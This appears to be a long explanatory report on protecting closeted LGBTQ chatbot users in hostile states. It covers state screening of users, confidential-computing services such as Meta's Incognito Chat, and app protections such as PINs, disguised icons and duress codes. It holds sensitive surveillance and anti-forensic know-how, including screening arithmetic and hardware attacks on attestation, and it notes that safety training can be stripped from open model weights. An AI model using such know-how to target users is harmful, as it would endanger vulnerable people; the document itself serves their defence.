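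A state that controls an internet provider can record all of its customers' traffic there. The provider knows who pays for each line, so the state doesn't have to work out whose connection it is watching. It also doesn't need to ask the company in California for anything, so the company has no chance to refuse, and the user sees no sign of the recording. A Russian who chooses a foreign companion to keep his chats from the FSB still reaches it through a Russian network.

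Microsoft advises worried users to avoid sensitive topics on untrusted networks, use a VPN and prefer services that have fixed the problem. For someone in a hostile state, every network in the country may be untrusted. A VPN makes the observer's task harder by hiding which service the user is talking to, but researchers have identified websites from the traffic patterns that remain visible through one.

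### Screening a million users

A government could apply either method to a whole population, using text it holds or traffic it records. Suppose it screens one million chatbot users, 3% of whom are gay, with a program that flags 90% of the gay users and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The program would flag 27,000 gay users (90% of 30,000) and 48,500 others (5% of 970,000), so only about 36% of those flagged would be gay.

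The numbers are invented, since nobody has measured these rates for orientation. Changing them shows what matters most:

| Gay users caught | Other users wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flagged users who are gay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 27,000 | 48,500 | 36% |
| 90% | 1% | 27,000 | 9,700 | 74% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 27,000 | 970 | 97% |
| 20% | 5% | 6,000 | 48,500 | 11% |

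The error rate among straight users has the largest effect because there are so many of them. The last row may be the most realistic of the four, since many closeted users will never write anything that reveals their orientation.

These figures also assume that the program judges each user once. If it judged every chat and raised one false alarm per 1,000 chats, a straight user who had 300 chats in a year would have about a 26% chance of triggering at least one. An observer could disregard isolated alarms, but some people would trigger false alarms repeatedly, such as a novelist writing a gay love story, a mother whose son has just come out, or a man who role-plays as a woman.

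Such screening may still be useful to a hostile government, although no fair court would convict on a 36% chance and no police force could investigate 75,500 people. Even Senegal's crackdown led to only a few hundred arrests in ten months.

But a list can help police without proving that anyone on it is gay. Someone on it would be 12 times as likely to be gay as a user chosen at random. That would give officers who wanted one a reason to stop people and search their phones, and the searches would then supply the evidence. The 48,500 straight people on the list would face the same searches, and some of them would have something else on their phones that the police could use.

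A government that doesn't care about false accusations would also be slow to discover its errors. If officers beat and threatened flagged people, as they have other suspects, some straight men would confess, and each confession would look like proof that the program worked. Former detainees have described officers making up chats, and officers willing to do that have little reason to worry about false alarms.

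Screening could frighten people even if it hardly worked. Fear of arrest kept HIV patients in Senegal away from clinics, and a rumour that the state could detect gay chatbot users might similarly keep people from seeking advice. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (2021) criticises the weak methods behind systems that are said to predict orientation, and the confusion over what they measure. It also warns that these systems could make taking part in online spaces riskier for queer people, whom authorities in many countries already track through social media and dating apps.

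None of these studies reports a government using inference from text, matching by language model or traffic analysis to find gay chatbot users. Lermen et al. and Microsoft raise state surveillance only as a possibility. The closest documented case is AlienChat, where the police were looking for obscenity and could read the full text.

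## Running the model on the phone or in servers the operator cannot read

If a message never leaves the user's phone, nobody can subpoena it from the company, steal it from a server or intercept it in transit. Some apps keep messages there by running the language model on the phone. Other services run the model on a server, inside hardware that should stop even their own staff from reading the text. Either approach removes copies that a court or a thief could otherwise reach, but neither protects the chats from an officer who has the phone.

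### A model on the phone

With on-device processing, Moussa's app downloads the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model replies. After that it needs no connection. When he types that he thinks he is in love with a man at work, the phone's processor uses the weights to calculate the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most apps also save the conversation to a file on the phone.

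Moussa can check whether the model runs on his phone by switching on airplane mode and seeing if the chatbot still answers. The test can't show whether the app sends the chat somewhere when he reconnects. Even if the developer is honest, the app may contact a server to search the web, turn speech into text, report a crash or use a larger model from the same menu.

The main obstacle is memory. The weights alone need:

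memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Each parameter is one of the numbers in the weights. Developers often store a parameter in 16 bits, but they can round it to 4 bits with some loss of quality. A model with 3 billion parameters at 4 bits needs 3 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.5 billion bytes, or 1.5 GB.

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 0.5 GB |
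| 3 billion | 6 GB | 1.5 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |

The conversation takes up more memory as it grows, and the operating system and other apps use memory too. Many of the cheap Android phones sold in West Africa have only 2 to 4 GB of memory. A 1-billion-parameter model fits on a 4 GB phone, and a 3-billion-parameter model barely fits. Someone in Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates with an expensive 12 GB phone could run an 8-billion-parameter model, but no ordinary phone can hold a 70-billion-parameter one.

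Speed is a problem too, because the phone normally has to read all the model's weights for each token. If its memory delivers 12 GB a second, a 1.5 GB model can write at most eight tokens a second, roughly as fast as people read. Even if a 35 GB model fitted in memory, it would take about three seconds per token.

Small models can now hold a fluent, sympathetic conversation in English or French. They are weaker than large ones at facts, at keeping track of a long story, and at languages with little training text, such as Wolof. Apple designs its own phone chips but still sends complex reasoning to servers, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. A companion needs less knowledge than a coding assistant, but a small model could give Moussa a dangerously wrong answer if he asked what Senegalese law punishes.

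### What local apps still give away

People who want a local model can install PocketPal AI on a phone, or Ollama or LM Studio on a computer. SillyTavern, a program for chatting with invented characters, comes closest to a companion app. It can connect to a model on the user's own computer or on a company's server, but the chat stays on the user's computer only if the model is local. Ollama also offers models that run on its own servers, so its users have to check where the model they picked runs.

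The app store records the installation under the user's account. The weights usually come from Hugging Face, a model-hosting website that receives the user's IP address and the name of the model they chose. Some names show that the model is meant for erotic role play. This information does not include the conversation.

Other software on the phone may read the conversation, though. Cluley reports in *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages* that the messaging app Signal started blocking Apple's and Google's assistants in November 2026 because they can see what is on the screen. A local chat app without such a block could expose Moussa's confession to an assistant that sends it to a server.

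### Why WhatsApp's method does not work for a cloud chatbot

Christakis and Swire (2026) point out in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* that WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption works because the recipient is a person whose device can decrypt the message. When the recipient is a model too large for a phone, the company's server has to decrypt the message.

Cryptographers can compute on encrypted text without decrypting it, but Biderman, Narayan and Ré write in *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) that existing techniques either reduce the quality of the replies or are several orders of magnitude slower.

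A company can still encrypt the saved history with a key that only the user holds. When Moussa reopens the chat, his phone downloads the encrypted text and decrypts it. The phone then sends the earlier messages to the model with his new one, because the model needs them for context. The server should discard everything once it has replied. Neither a thief who copied the company's database nor a prosecutor who ordered the company to hand over old chats would get anything readable.

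Proton, a Swiss company, can't read the saved chats of its chatbot Lumo, but its servers do decrypt each message to answer it, and users have to trust Proton's promise not to log it. A court could order the company to start recording one user's chats. In 2021 the Swiss authorities made Proton log the IP address of a French climate activist who used its email service. A request from Senegal's government about consensual sex between men should fail, since that is legal in Switzerland.

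### Hardware that locks the operator out

Confidential computing closes the gap that Lumo leaves. The server's processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory. The company's administrators control the rest of the machine but should not be able to see inside this area. Meta uses this method for Incognito Chat, a private mode of the Meta AI assistant on WhatsApp that it launched in May 2026.

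Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company revised in October 2026, describes the steps. If Moussa started an Incognito Chat, they would go like this:

1. His phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app but not whose.
2. The phone contacts Meta through a relay run by another company. The relay can see his IP address but not his message, and Meta can see the encrypted message but not the address.
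3. The server's chip produces a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key specific to that chip. This proof is called remote attestation.
4. The phone checks that the signature traces back to AMD, which makes the chip, and that the fingerprint appears in a public log maintained by Cloudflare, an internet company. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing.
5. The phone encrypts the message with a temporary key shared only with the protected area. The model reads the message there, writes a reply and encrypts it for the phone.

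The protected area keeps nothing afterwards, so the phone resends the conversation with every new message. Meta therefore has no log to hand over.

Remote attestation shows which software is running, but somebody still has to read that software to know whether it is safe. Meta lets eligible researchers inspect its programs but keeps the models and their hidden instructions private. Trail of Bits' security audit *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026) reports that outsiders could not rebuild the software image, which made it harder to confirm that the code they had read was the code on the server.

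Web search is an exception to the secrecy. To get current information, the model can write a search query from the conversation and send it in readable form to Meta, which passes it to a search engine. Meta does not attach the user's identity, and it limits each prompt to five queries of up to 100 characters, but a query such as "gay support group Dakar" fits within that length. The user can read the queries afterwards and can turn web search off beforehand.

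### What auditors and attackers found

Trail of Bits reported 28 problems, eight of them serious. One would have let the software that manages the server read the protected memory. Meta fixed all eight before launch, according to Christakis and Swire. In an earlier audit, the security company NCC Group (2025) confirmed that the system's existing feature for summarising WhatsApp messages kept no user data after processing. It also concluded that attacks on chosen users were infeasible unless Meta colluded with its outside partners.

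TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the public log in May. Thirty had never moved past their first entry, and the other ten had not been set up. This casts doubt on whether outsiders could check the system at that point, though it doesn't mean Meta could read anyone's chats.

Researchers have also broken the hardware protections. In TEE.fail, one of the attacks that Christakis and Swire mention, researchers with physical access to a server spied on the connection between its processor and memory and extracted the secret keys that chips use to sign attestations. An attacker with such a key could pass off an ordinary computer as a protected one, and a phone might send it readable messages. Intel and AMD replied that their protections do not cover physical attacks of this kind.

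Meta's white paper also acknowledges that researchers have sometimes bypassed the protections using only software on the server. The graphics chips Meta uses don't encrypt their memory or the links between them. Meta argues that the links are hard to tap because they are so fast and because nobody sells equipment for it.

NCC Group judged hardware attacks infeasible only if the public log identified individual chips. Trail of Bits then found that attestations were not tied to Meta's machines. The October white paper adds a public list of authorised chips, so a phone should now reject a signature made with a key stolen from someone else's server.

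Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security blog whose author supports the technology, argues that the list of its known vulnerabilities grows every year and that attestation infrastructure does not work at scale. A commenter quoted by InfoQ (2025) raised the concern that a chip maker holds keys and a government could compel it to share access.

Moussa has far less reason to worry about these attacks than a target of American intelligence does, because an officer in Dakar can't get into Meta's data centre or give orders to AMD. But the state can record his encrypted traffic at the internet provider. Trail of Bits listed a weakness that would let anyone who stores such traffic decrypt it years later with a quantum computer. No existing quantum computer can do this, but what Moussa writes now may still endanger him in 2040.

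### The private services in late 2026

| Service | Where people can use it | Can the operator read a message while answering it? | Saved history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple Intelligence features on Apple devices | It should not be able to | Not on the server |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Some features of Pixel phones | It should not be able to | Depends on the feature |
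| Meta's Private Processing | Incognito Chat in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app, during a gradual rollout | It should not be able to | None |
| Confer | Its own chatbot | It should not be able to | Encrypted with the user's key |
| Lumo | Its own chatbot | Yes | Encrypted with the user's key |

Apple published the earliest of these designs, *Private Cloud Compute*, in 2024. Apple promises that nobody but the user can see the data, "not even Apple staff", even during processing. In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres. It publishes the programs for inspection and says that attestation for the most sensitive components relies on at least two independent suppliers, so one dishonest chip maker should not be enough to defeat it. During the summer preview, the Google servers did not yet have all the protections.

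Google introduced its version in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute* names Magic Cue, which makes suggestions, and Recorder, which summarises recordings, as the features that use it. Ordinary Gemini conversations are not among them, and in May 2026 Christakis and Swire were still asking whether Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would follow Meta in protecting chats. The Hacker News (2025) reports that NCC Group found that timing could be used to unmask users of Google's relay under certain conditions. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once.

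Confer is a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal. It uses protected hardware, and Goodin (2026) reports that it runs entirely on open-source software. Freedom of the Press Foundation says the user's device generates and keeps the key. According to a Privacy Guides forum thread about *Confer*, the free version allows 20 messages a day and five active chats, which is not much for somebody who talks to a companion every night. A paid subscription costs about $35 a month, which is a lot of money in Senegal, and leaves a payment record. A user in the same thread complained that signing in required a Google account. That would link Moussa's everyday identity to the service, although not to the text of his chats.

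In March 2026 Marlinspike announced that he would help build Confer's technology into Meta AI while keeping Confer independent (Muffett, *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*). Confer was still operating in late November.

"Encrypted" can also describe only part of a message's route. Bednar explains in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* that Venice, another private AI service, decrypts messages at a router rather than on the machine that runs the model. Venice can prove what software the router runs, but the message still has to travel from there to the model. A wrapper app would have the same problem if it protected its own server but sent readable text to a model supplier.

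### How each option holds up against the four routes

| Option | Phone search | Legal compulsion | Leak or sale | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the phone | Exposed if the app saves chats | No company has the chat | No server copy; a phone backup may hold one | No chat traffic to watch |
| Encrypted history only (Lumo) | Exposed while signed in | Old chats unreadable; a court could order recording of new ones | Stolen chats unreadable | Traffic still visible |
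| Protected hardware with encrypted history (Confer) | Exposed while signed in | Chats unreadable; account details available | Chats unreadable; account details could leak | Traffic still visible |
| Protected hardware without history (Incognito Chat) | Little left after the session ends | No chat to hand over | No chat to steal | Traffic still visible |

A local model protects best against governments and thieves who can't get to the phone. It also works when the state blocks the internet or a particular service. But it keeps the whole chat record on the phone, which is the device police in Dakar search first.

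Keeping no server copy can hurt the defence. If police fabricated messages, Moussa's lawyer could not use a company's timestamps to challenge them, because the only record would be on the phone the police had been using.

Encrypted history no longer protects the chats once the phone is unlocked, because the phone has the key. It protects against requests for, or thefts of, copies stored elsewhere. Incognito Chat does better, since locking the phone or closing the app ends the session and erases its context. Moussa also doesn't need an unusual app to use it, since almost everyone in Senegal has WhatsApp on their phone. Screenshots and copied text remain after the session ends, as would an exported transparency report, a file WhatsApp can produce to show which messages the system processed. That feature is off by default, and a closeted user has good reason to leave it off.

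Protection against legal compulsion depends on the app as well as the server. Moussa's phone rejects altered server software only because the WhatsApp app checks for it. A government with enough power over Meta could order it to release an app that skips the check. Senegal doesn't have that power, but the United States might. Some people already distrust Meta's claims about WhatsApp. Ars Technica's *Texas AG sues Meta over claims that WhatsApp doesn't provide end-to-end encryption* (2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that the app lacks the encryption it advertises, though the allegation concerns messages between people rather than Incognito Chat.

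Every cloud option also produces encrypted traffic that the internet provider can analyse. Trail of Bits found that Meta's system did not disguise the length of the model's replies, and NCC Group said some risk of traffic analysis was unavoidable.

Friends can also bring AI into a conversation. Meta plans a feature called Side Chat that will let a WhatsApp user ask Meta AI about an existing conversation, including what the other person wrote. Moussa could confide in a friend who then asks the AI for advice. Private Processing should keep Meta from reading the messages, and WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting lets a user keep them from going to the AI. But *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) argues that AI features still conflict with secure messaging, which assumes that a conversation stays between its participants.

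### When the app disappears from the store

A government can keep people from getting a private chatbot by having it removed from the app stores. In 2024 Apple took WhatsApp and Signal off its Chinese store on the government's orders. A similar order in a hostile state would keep new users from getting Incognito Chat, and the state could also block its servers for people who already have the app.

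A local app is harder to shut down because an installed copy keeps working without a connection. After a shutdown, however, it would stop receiving security fixes, and a user who deleted it before a checkpoint might be unable to reinstall it. Android users can often install an app from a file, but a file from a stranger may contain spyware. iPhone users have fewer ways to install apps from outside the App Store.

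### Nobody to notice a crisis

Private services give up the human review that ordinary services use to catch signs of suicide. Inside Meta's protected hardware, automated filters can still examine the text, and the model can refuse a dangerous request or recommend a helpline. Christakis and Swire explain that these filters work without showing Meta anything. Meta's staff see a conversation only if the user reports it.

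A model on the phone has even fewer safeguards. Its developer can train it to respond well to suicidal messages, but anyone can remove that training from downloadable weights, and some models shared for role play have been modified this way. A model small enough to run on a phone may also miss a hint that a larger one would catch.

Marlinspike opposes AI companies watching their users and sees the monitoring itself as the danger (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*). Christakis and Swire ask whether the help to investigators is enough to justify keeping everyone's chats readable.

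The choice is harder for Moussa than for a user in a safe country. He would be safer asking about his feelings if the chatbot's operator could not read the conversation, but that privacy would make him less safe if he were thinking of suicide and had told nobody else.

A sealed service can still monitor its users. China requires alerts to guardians or emergency contacts, and a developer could program the protected area to send them. The hardware would then protect the reporting software along with the chat, and only people who had read the code would know it was there.

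### Companion services have not adopted this

No major dedicated companion service is known to offer either a model that runs entirely on the phone or a server its operator can't read. Replika sends messages to outside model suppliers, and Character.AI's outside moderators need readable text.

The technology would not be the main difficulty. Biderman and colleagues built a private chat system on protected graphics chips and found that it added negligible delay. A companion could keep its memories on the user's phone, or encrypted with the user's key on a server, and send only the relevant ones to those chips. Confer already combines protected hardware with saved chats, although it is a general assistant, not a companion.

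The business would have to change more. A company that can't read its users' chats can't train on them, and it has less information about why people cancel their subscriptions. Its staff also can't search chats for minors or users in danger, which regulators increasingly expect of companion apps. But Christakis and Swire note that a company without access to chats has less knowledge for a court to hold against it.

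Meta gave up memory to make Incognito Chat private, so each session starts with no knowledge of the user. That suits a question about HIV treatment but makes for a poor companion. ChatAI's *WhatsApp's New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* reports that WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, may eventually let people keep some history. He compared the system to "a giant phone for AI" whose passcode the company doesn't have. If WhatsApp adds that history, police who make Moussa unlock his phone may be able to read it.

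## Deletion, disguise and locks against a phone search

When police make Moussa unlock his phone, encryption on a company's server no longer helps him. What they can read depends on what he or the app has deleted, what the app hides, and whether a second lock protects the chats.

Dating and messaging apps have offered such protections for years. The best evidence about them comes from research by ARTICLE 19 (2024), a London organisation that campaigns for freedom of expression. Rigot, who studied the court files, also led this research. Between 2019 and 2024 her team interviewed 93 LGBTQ people and surveyed more than 5,000 in eight countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Forty-seven of the 93 interviewees had had their phones searched. The research covered dating, messaging and social media apps, so any lesson for chatbots is an inference.

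### Messages that delete themselves

With disappearing messages, the user picks a period, such as 24 hours, and the app deletes each message from both people's phones after that time. The defence lawyers in the court-file study would have preferred that the evidence had never existed, and 16 of the 20 asked for timed messages or better ways to delete them. Rigot recommended timers as a default.

In December 2021, WhatsApp added more durations to its existing timer for disappearing messages and let users apply it to all their new one-to-one chats, as announced in Meta's *More Control and Privacy on WhatsApp With Default Disappearing Messages* (2021). Rigot links the change to her research. The default applies only if a user turns it on.

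How much an officer can read depends on the length of the deletion timer. If Moussa writes 50 messages a night, a 24-hour timer leaves about 50 of them on his phone, and a 90-day timer leaves 4,500. Replika's 24-month retention would leave about 36,500.

A disappearing-message timer in a companion app would have to delete more copies than one on WhatsApp, because the messages go to a company's servers instead of a friend's phone. It would have to remove each message from the company's database, the model supplier's logs and any phone backup made before the time ran out, and clear anything the companion's memory had kept from it.

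Deleted text can survive on the phone too. Apps usually keep chats in a database, and deleting a message often only marks its space as free, so a specialist tool may recover the words until something overwrites them. An app can prevent this by encrypting its stored chats and destroying the key.

Rigot found no sign in her court files that police had recovered deleted messages. In the later research, four of the 93 interviewees told ARTICLE 19 that police had opened their phones with outside technology. One Lebanese trans woman watched officers connect her phone to a laptop and send her private photos to one another. Her account shows that police can copy what is on a phone, but not that they can recover what its owner has deleted.

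### A separate code for the app

Anyone opening an app locked with a PIN must enter the code, even if the phone is unlocked. WhatsApp can also hide chosen chats in a folder that appears only when the user types a secret code into the search bar. An officer who doesn't know the folder exists has no reason to ask for the code. ARTICLE 19 praised this design in 2024 but objected that it also relied on fingerprint or face recognition.

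An officer can unlock a phone by pressing a handcuffed man's finger to the sensor, but he needs the man's cooperation to get a code. Police forced seven of the 93 interviewees to open their phones by fingerprint or face, and used violence against five of them. ARTICLE 19 therefore advises against locking an app with either. Grindr's help page *Getting in the safety zone* suggests a PIN or biometric login, and the PIN is the better choice in Dakar.

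Police can still beat or threaten someone into giving up the code, but refusing has sometimes worked. In three Egyptian case files, prosecutors could not open a phone because its owner had refused to give the PIN or forgotten it, and ARTICLE 19 reports that the charges were lower as a result. Fifteen of the 93 interviewees had taken drastic steps to keep police out, such as breaking the phone or claiming to have forgotten the code. They often escaped further charges, though they risked violence. The interviews may overstate how well these steps worked, because people still in prison were unlikely to be interviewed.

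Since 2024, iPhones and some Android phones have also let users lock or hide individual apps. The iPhone lock normally accepts the phone's own passcode, so it does little against an officer who has it. A separate code in the companion app would protect Moussa better.

### Disguised icons and quiet notifications

Grindr learned that soldiers at checkpoints in Beirut were abusing users after recognising the app on their phones. It now lets people replace its icon with a neutral one, such as a calculator.

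ARTICLE 19 says that for the disguise to work, an app must change its icon, name, notifications and entry in the list of recently used apps. Notifications are a common weakness because they may still show the app's real name. Their sound can also expose a user, as when Grindr's distinctive notification sound outed a Moroccan police officer to the people around him at a police station.

Disguising an app protects against a quick look through a phone, but Superbloom's *Feature Guide for High-Risk Contexts* (2025) points out that it fails against software that lists the installed apps. ARTICLE 19 warns that police may also eventually learn to recognize the false icons.

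There is stronger evidence that people want Grindr's disguised app icon than that it protects them. Of 5,018 survey respondents, 2,239 (45%) had used it. In a separate question, 2,430 of 4,128 (59%) said such features determined which apps they used. The best evidence of protection is one case from Egypt, where police released someone after failing to find the disguised dating app. According to ARTICLE 19, that person also told police they had forgotten their social media passwords, so the disguise may not have been the only reason for the release.

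A general assistant needs less disguise than a dedicated companion app, whose notifications may show the companion's name and face. Turning notifications off is safest, and the next safest option is a plain "New message" with no sender.

### Panic buttons and duress codes

A panic button lets the user immediately lock the app or erase its contents. Seven of the defence lawyers and 11 of ARTICLE 19's 93 interviewees asked for one. Some interviewees also wanted the button to alert trusted friends, and ARTICLE 19 suggests letting a trusted contact wipe the phone remotely.

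Officers can block a remote wipe by switching the phone to airplane mode, which stops the command from arriving. Superbloom describes a group on the messaging app Telegram that guards against this by keeping as little as possible on the phone. If Moussa's companion app worked that way, an officer who cut the connection would see almost nothing, and a friend in Paris could sign the phone out if it stayed online. But the full history would be on the company's server, where a thief could steal it or a court could order its release.

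A duress code lets a user appear to obey an officer's order to unlock an app while actually erasing or hiding its contents. In one version, entering the wrong PIN three times erases the app's contents and shows an error message, so the user can pretend to be nervous and forgetful. Grindr introduced this in a few high-risk countries, and there are anecdotes of people relying on it. In another version, a second code opens a clean profile and leaves the real one intact but hidden.

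One person in Sudan told ARTICLE 19 that they had used a "Kill Mode" that made their phone look empty, and police released them for lack of evidence. This method is less useful once police know about it, because they may then suspect any clean profile. Someone who has no hidden profile can't prove it, and officers may keep hurting them for a code that doesn't exist.

Wiping a phone during an arrest can lead to a charge of tampering with evidence, and it may destroy messages that would help the defence.

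### When an empty phone looks suspicious

Superbloom found that users worry about phones that look "suspiciously clean". The guide suggests letting users hide only the chats they mark as sensitive, so that an officer sees an ordinary history instead of a blank screen. This is easier with a general assistant than with a companion app, where a two-year-old account with no conversations would look unusual. If Moussa keeps his questions about recipes and spreadsheets and uses a temporary chat to talk about the man at work, his saved history looks normal.

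Deletion also has to be thorough. One Sudanese interviewee had deleted almost everything before officers searched his phone, but they found a message from another man that called him "Habibi", a common Arabic term of endearment. They threatened him with a forced anal examination and with telling his family.

### Design from the Margins

Companies often treat people like Moussa as "edge cases", unusual users whose problems can wait until the product works for everyone else. Rigot's *Design From the Margins* (Belfer Center, 2022) proposes the opposite order. Designers first identify the people a product could harm most and the law protects least. They learn how police or others use the technology against these people, and how these people already protect themselves. They then design the product with them from the beginning and offer the result to everybody.

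Grindr developed screenshot blocking, disappearing photos and the option to unsend messages with dangerous countries in mind, then released them worldwide. WhatsApp told Rigot that designing for the people in most danger helps all users.

The Belfer Center paper overstates its case when it argues that what designers create for the most marginalised will always suit the wider public. A Jordanian interviewee wanted to keep the ability to take screenshots because they were useful evidence of racism and homophobia on the apps. Deletion that leaves no trace can also help someone who sends threats. Superbloom warns that some protective features conflict and that no tool should have all of them.

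The argument holds better for optional features than for defaults. Almost anyone might want an app PIN, and those who don't can ignore it, whereas a companion that forgets everything by default would disappoint most of its customers. But a feature that many people use also makes the people who need it most less conspicuous, because an officer can't treat a PIN as a sign of anything if half the country has one.

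### A safe default for companion apps

For users in countries that punish them, a companion app could start with these settings:

- It saves no history and deletes each conversation, including the supplier's copy, soon after it ends.
- It saves no memory unless the user chooses a particular fact to keep.
- It accepts a user without a real name or phone number.
- It has a neutral icon and sends no notifications.
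- It offers its own PIN, separate from the phone's, and a way to erase everything quickly.

A phone number can link a person to a phone they deny knowing about. In one Egyptian case, the accused denied knowing anything about a phone, but investigators looked up its number on Truecaller, an app that finds the name behind a number, and found his picture. In ARTICLE 19's survey, 1,472 of 5,018 respondents chose the phone number as the sign-up requirement that made them feel least safe, more than chose any other. Grindr doesn't require a profile photo, which Grindr (2026) presents as a privacy choice for users who need discretion.

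No major companion service offers the whole default. The table compares what the services discussed earlier provide.

| Service | What fits the safe default | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | Deletes text after 24 months | Keeps memories as long as the account exists; asks for a name, email address, birth date and pronouns |
| Character.AI | Deletes data on request | Sets no fixed retention period |
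| ChatGPT | Temporary chats stay out of the saved history; the icon is unremarkable | Users must choose temporary mode; OpenAI may keep those chats for 30 days |
| Confer | Encrypts saved chats with the user's key | An unlocked phone shows them; one user complained that signing in required a Google account |
| Incognito Chat | No history or memory; works inside WhatsApp | Needs a WhatsApp account, which uses a phone number |
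| Model on the phone | No server copy and no account with a chatbot company | Most apps save the chat on the phone |

None of these services is known to have a duress code or a clean second profile. Incognito Chat comes closest to the safe default, but it is a private mode for asking questions rather than a companion.

### Memory, safety rules and marked users

Removing memory takes away much of what people want from a companion. One respondent told Hobbs and colleagues that her assistant was useful because it "knows my history/context". A closeted user with nobody else to talk to may value this memory more than most people do, and may turn it back on as soon as the companion forgets a detail such as a colleague's name.

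The app could let him save facts one at a time, so he might keep his favourite football team and his cat's name but leave out the man at work. An automatic filter that blocked all memories about sexuality would be worse, because it would have to recognise the subject first, and a log entry showing that it had blocked such a memory would out him as surely as the memory itself. If he does want the companion to remember the colleague, the app could store that memory on his phone behind the second PIN. He would still lose some of the ease of a companion that remembers without being asked, and no design avoids that loss completely.

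Safety rules, however, encourage companies to collect more data, because regulators want companion services to keep children out and notice users in crisis. Hobbs and colleagues note that age-verification laws make it harder to use online communities anonymously.

An age check doesn't need to record the user's name, though. The app only needs to learn whether the user is old enough, and the checker can then delete the image, as Replika says its supplier must. In a crisis, the model can respond and suggest a helpline without anybody storing the conversation. The helpline has to be safe for the caller, so a list of LGBTQ-friendly organisations like the one Grindr links to would be better than a police number. ARTICLE 19 similarly warns that panic buttons should not contact the police unless the user sets them up that way.

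This doesn't replace a person who notices a user is in danger and acts. An app could let users name a trusted contact, as ChatGPT does, but it should hide the contact's details from anyone searching the phone. Some laws, such as China's rules on ages and emergency contacts, would prohibit parts of the safe default.

A special setting for dangerous countries could mark the people who use it if they have to switch it on. A thief with the company's database could then search for accounts in Senegal with "high-risk mode" enabled. If the app applies the setting to everyone in Senegal, it reveals nothing about Moussa except his country, which the company already knows.

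But location is an imperfect guide. If Moussa uses a VPN set to France, he would get the French settings. A Lyon resident who flies to Dakar for a wedding would arrive with two years of saved chats. The list of countries would also need constant attention, since Niger's new law went unreported for months. Companies can avoid much of this by following Grindr and giving everyone the protections that cause little inconvenience, such as neutral notifications, an app PIN and quick deletion. They would then need to vary by location only the settings that most users would miss, chiefly history and memory.

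### Advice to users, and who bears the burden

Digital-rights groups have written detailed advice on dating and messaging apps, but there is much less for LGBTQ people who use chatbots. ARTICLE 19 addresses its recommendations to technology companies. Hobbs and colleagues write for designers and policymakers, and urge them to build chatbots with LGBTQ privacy in mind. They regard chatbots as a vital if imperfect resource and don't tell people to stop using them.

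Applied to a companion chatbot, the existing advice would suggest that Moussa do the following:

1. Lock the phone with a long passcode and turn off fingerprint and face unlocking.
2. Turn off notifications for the chatbot.
3. Use a temporary or incognito mode for anything about his orientation, and leave out names and workplaces.
4. Check the saved memory as well as the chat list, and delete from both.
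5. Sign up with an email address he uses for nothing else, where the service allows it.
6. Sign out or remove the app before a checkpoint, a border or a family visit.

Removing the app clears the chats from the phone but usually not from the account. A user who also wants the company's copy gone has to delete the account first and allow time for the deletion to finish.

Precautions like these are a lot to ask of someone who may already be frightened. Qantara's *Sentenced for a selfie* describes Omar, an Egyptian man who wipes his phone every day. "It's like brushing my teeth," he said. Forgetting one evening could leave enough on the phone for police, and a list of precautions makes it easy to blame the person who forgot.

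ARTICLE 19 argues that the burden of protection should not fall only on individuals, because technology companies have human rights responsibilities to their users. Changing default settings is the most practical way for companies to share that burden. Superbloom notes that many deletion features work only if users know to turn them on, and that some people will never read safety tips. A company can change a default once for everyone, including people who don't know they are at risk.

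The advice is still useful in the meantime. Moussa can't wait for Replika to redesign its app, but he can turn off his notifications tonight. Only the companies can shorten a supplier's retention period, add a second PIN to an app that lacks one, or find out whether a deleted chat has left their backups.
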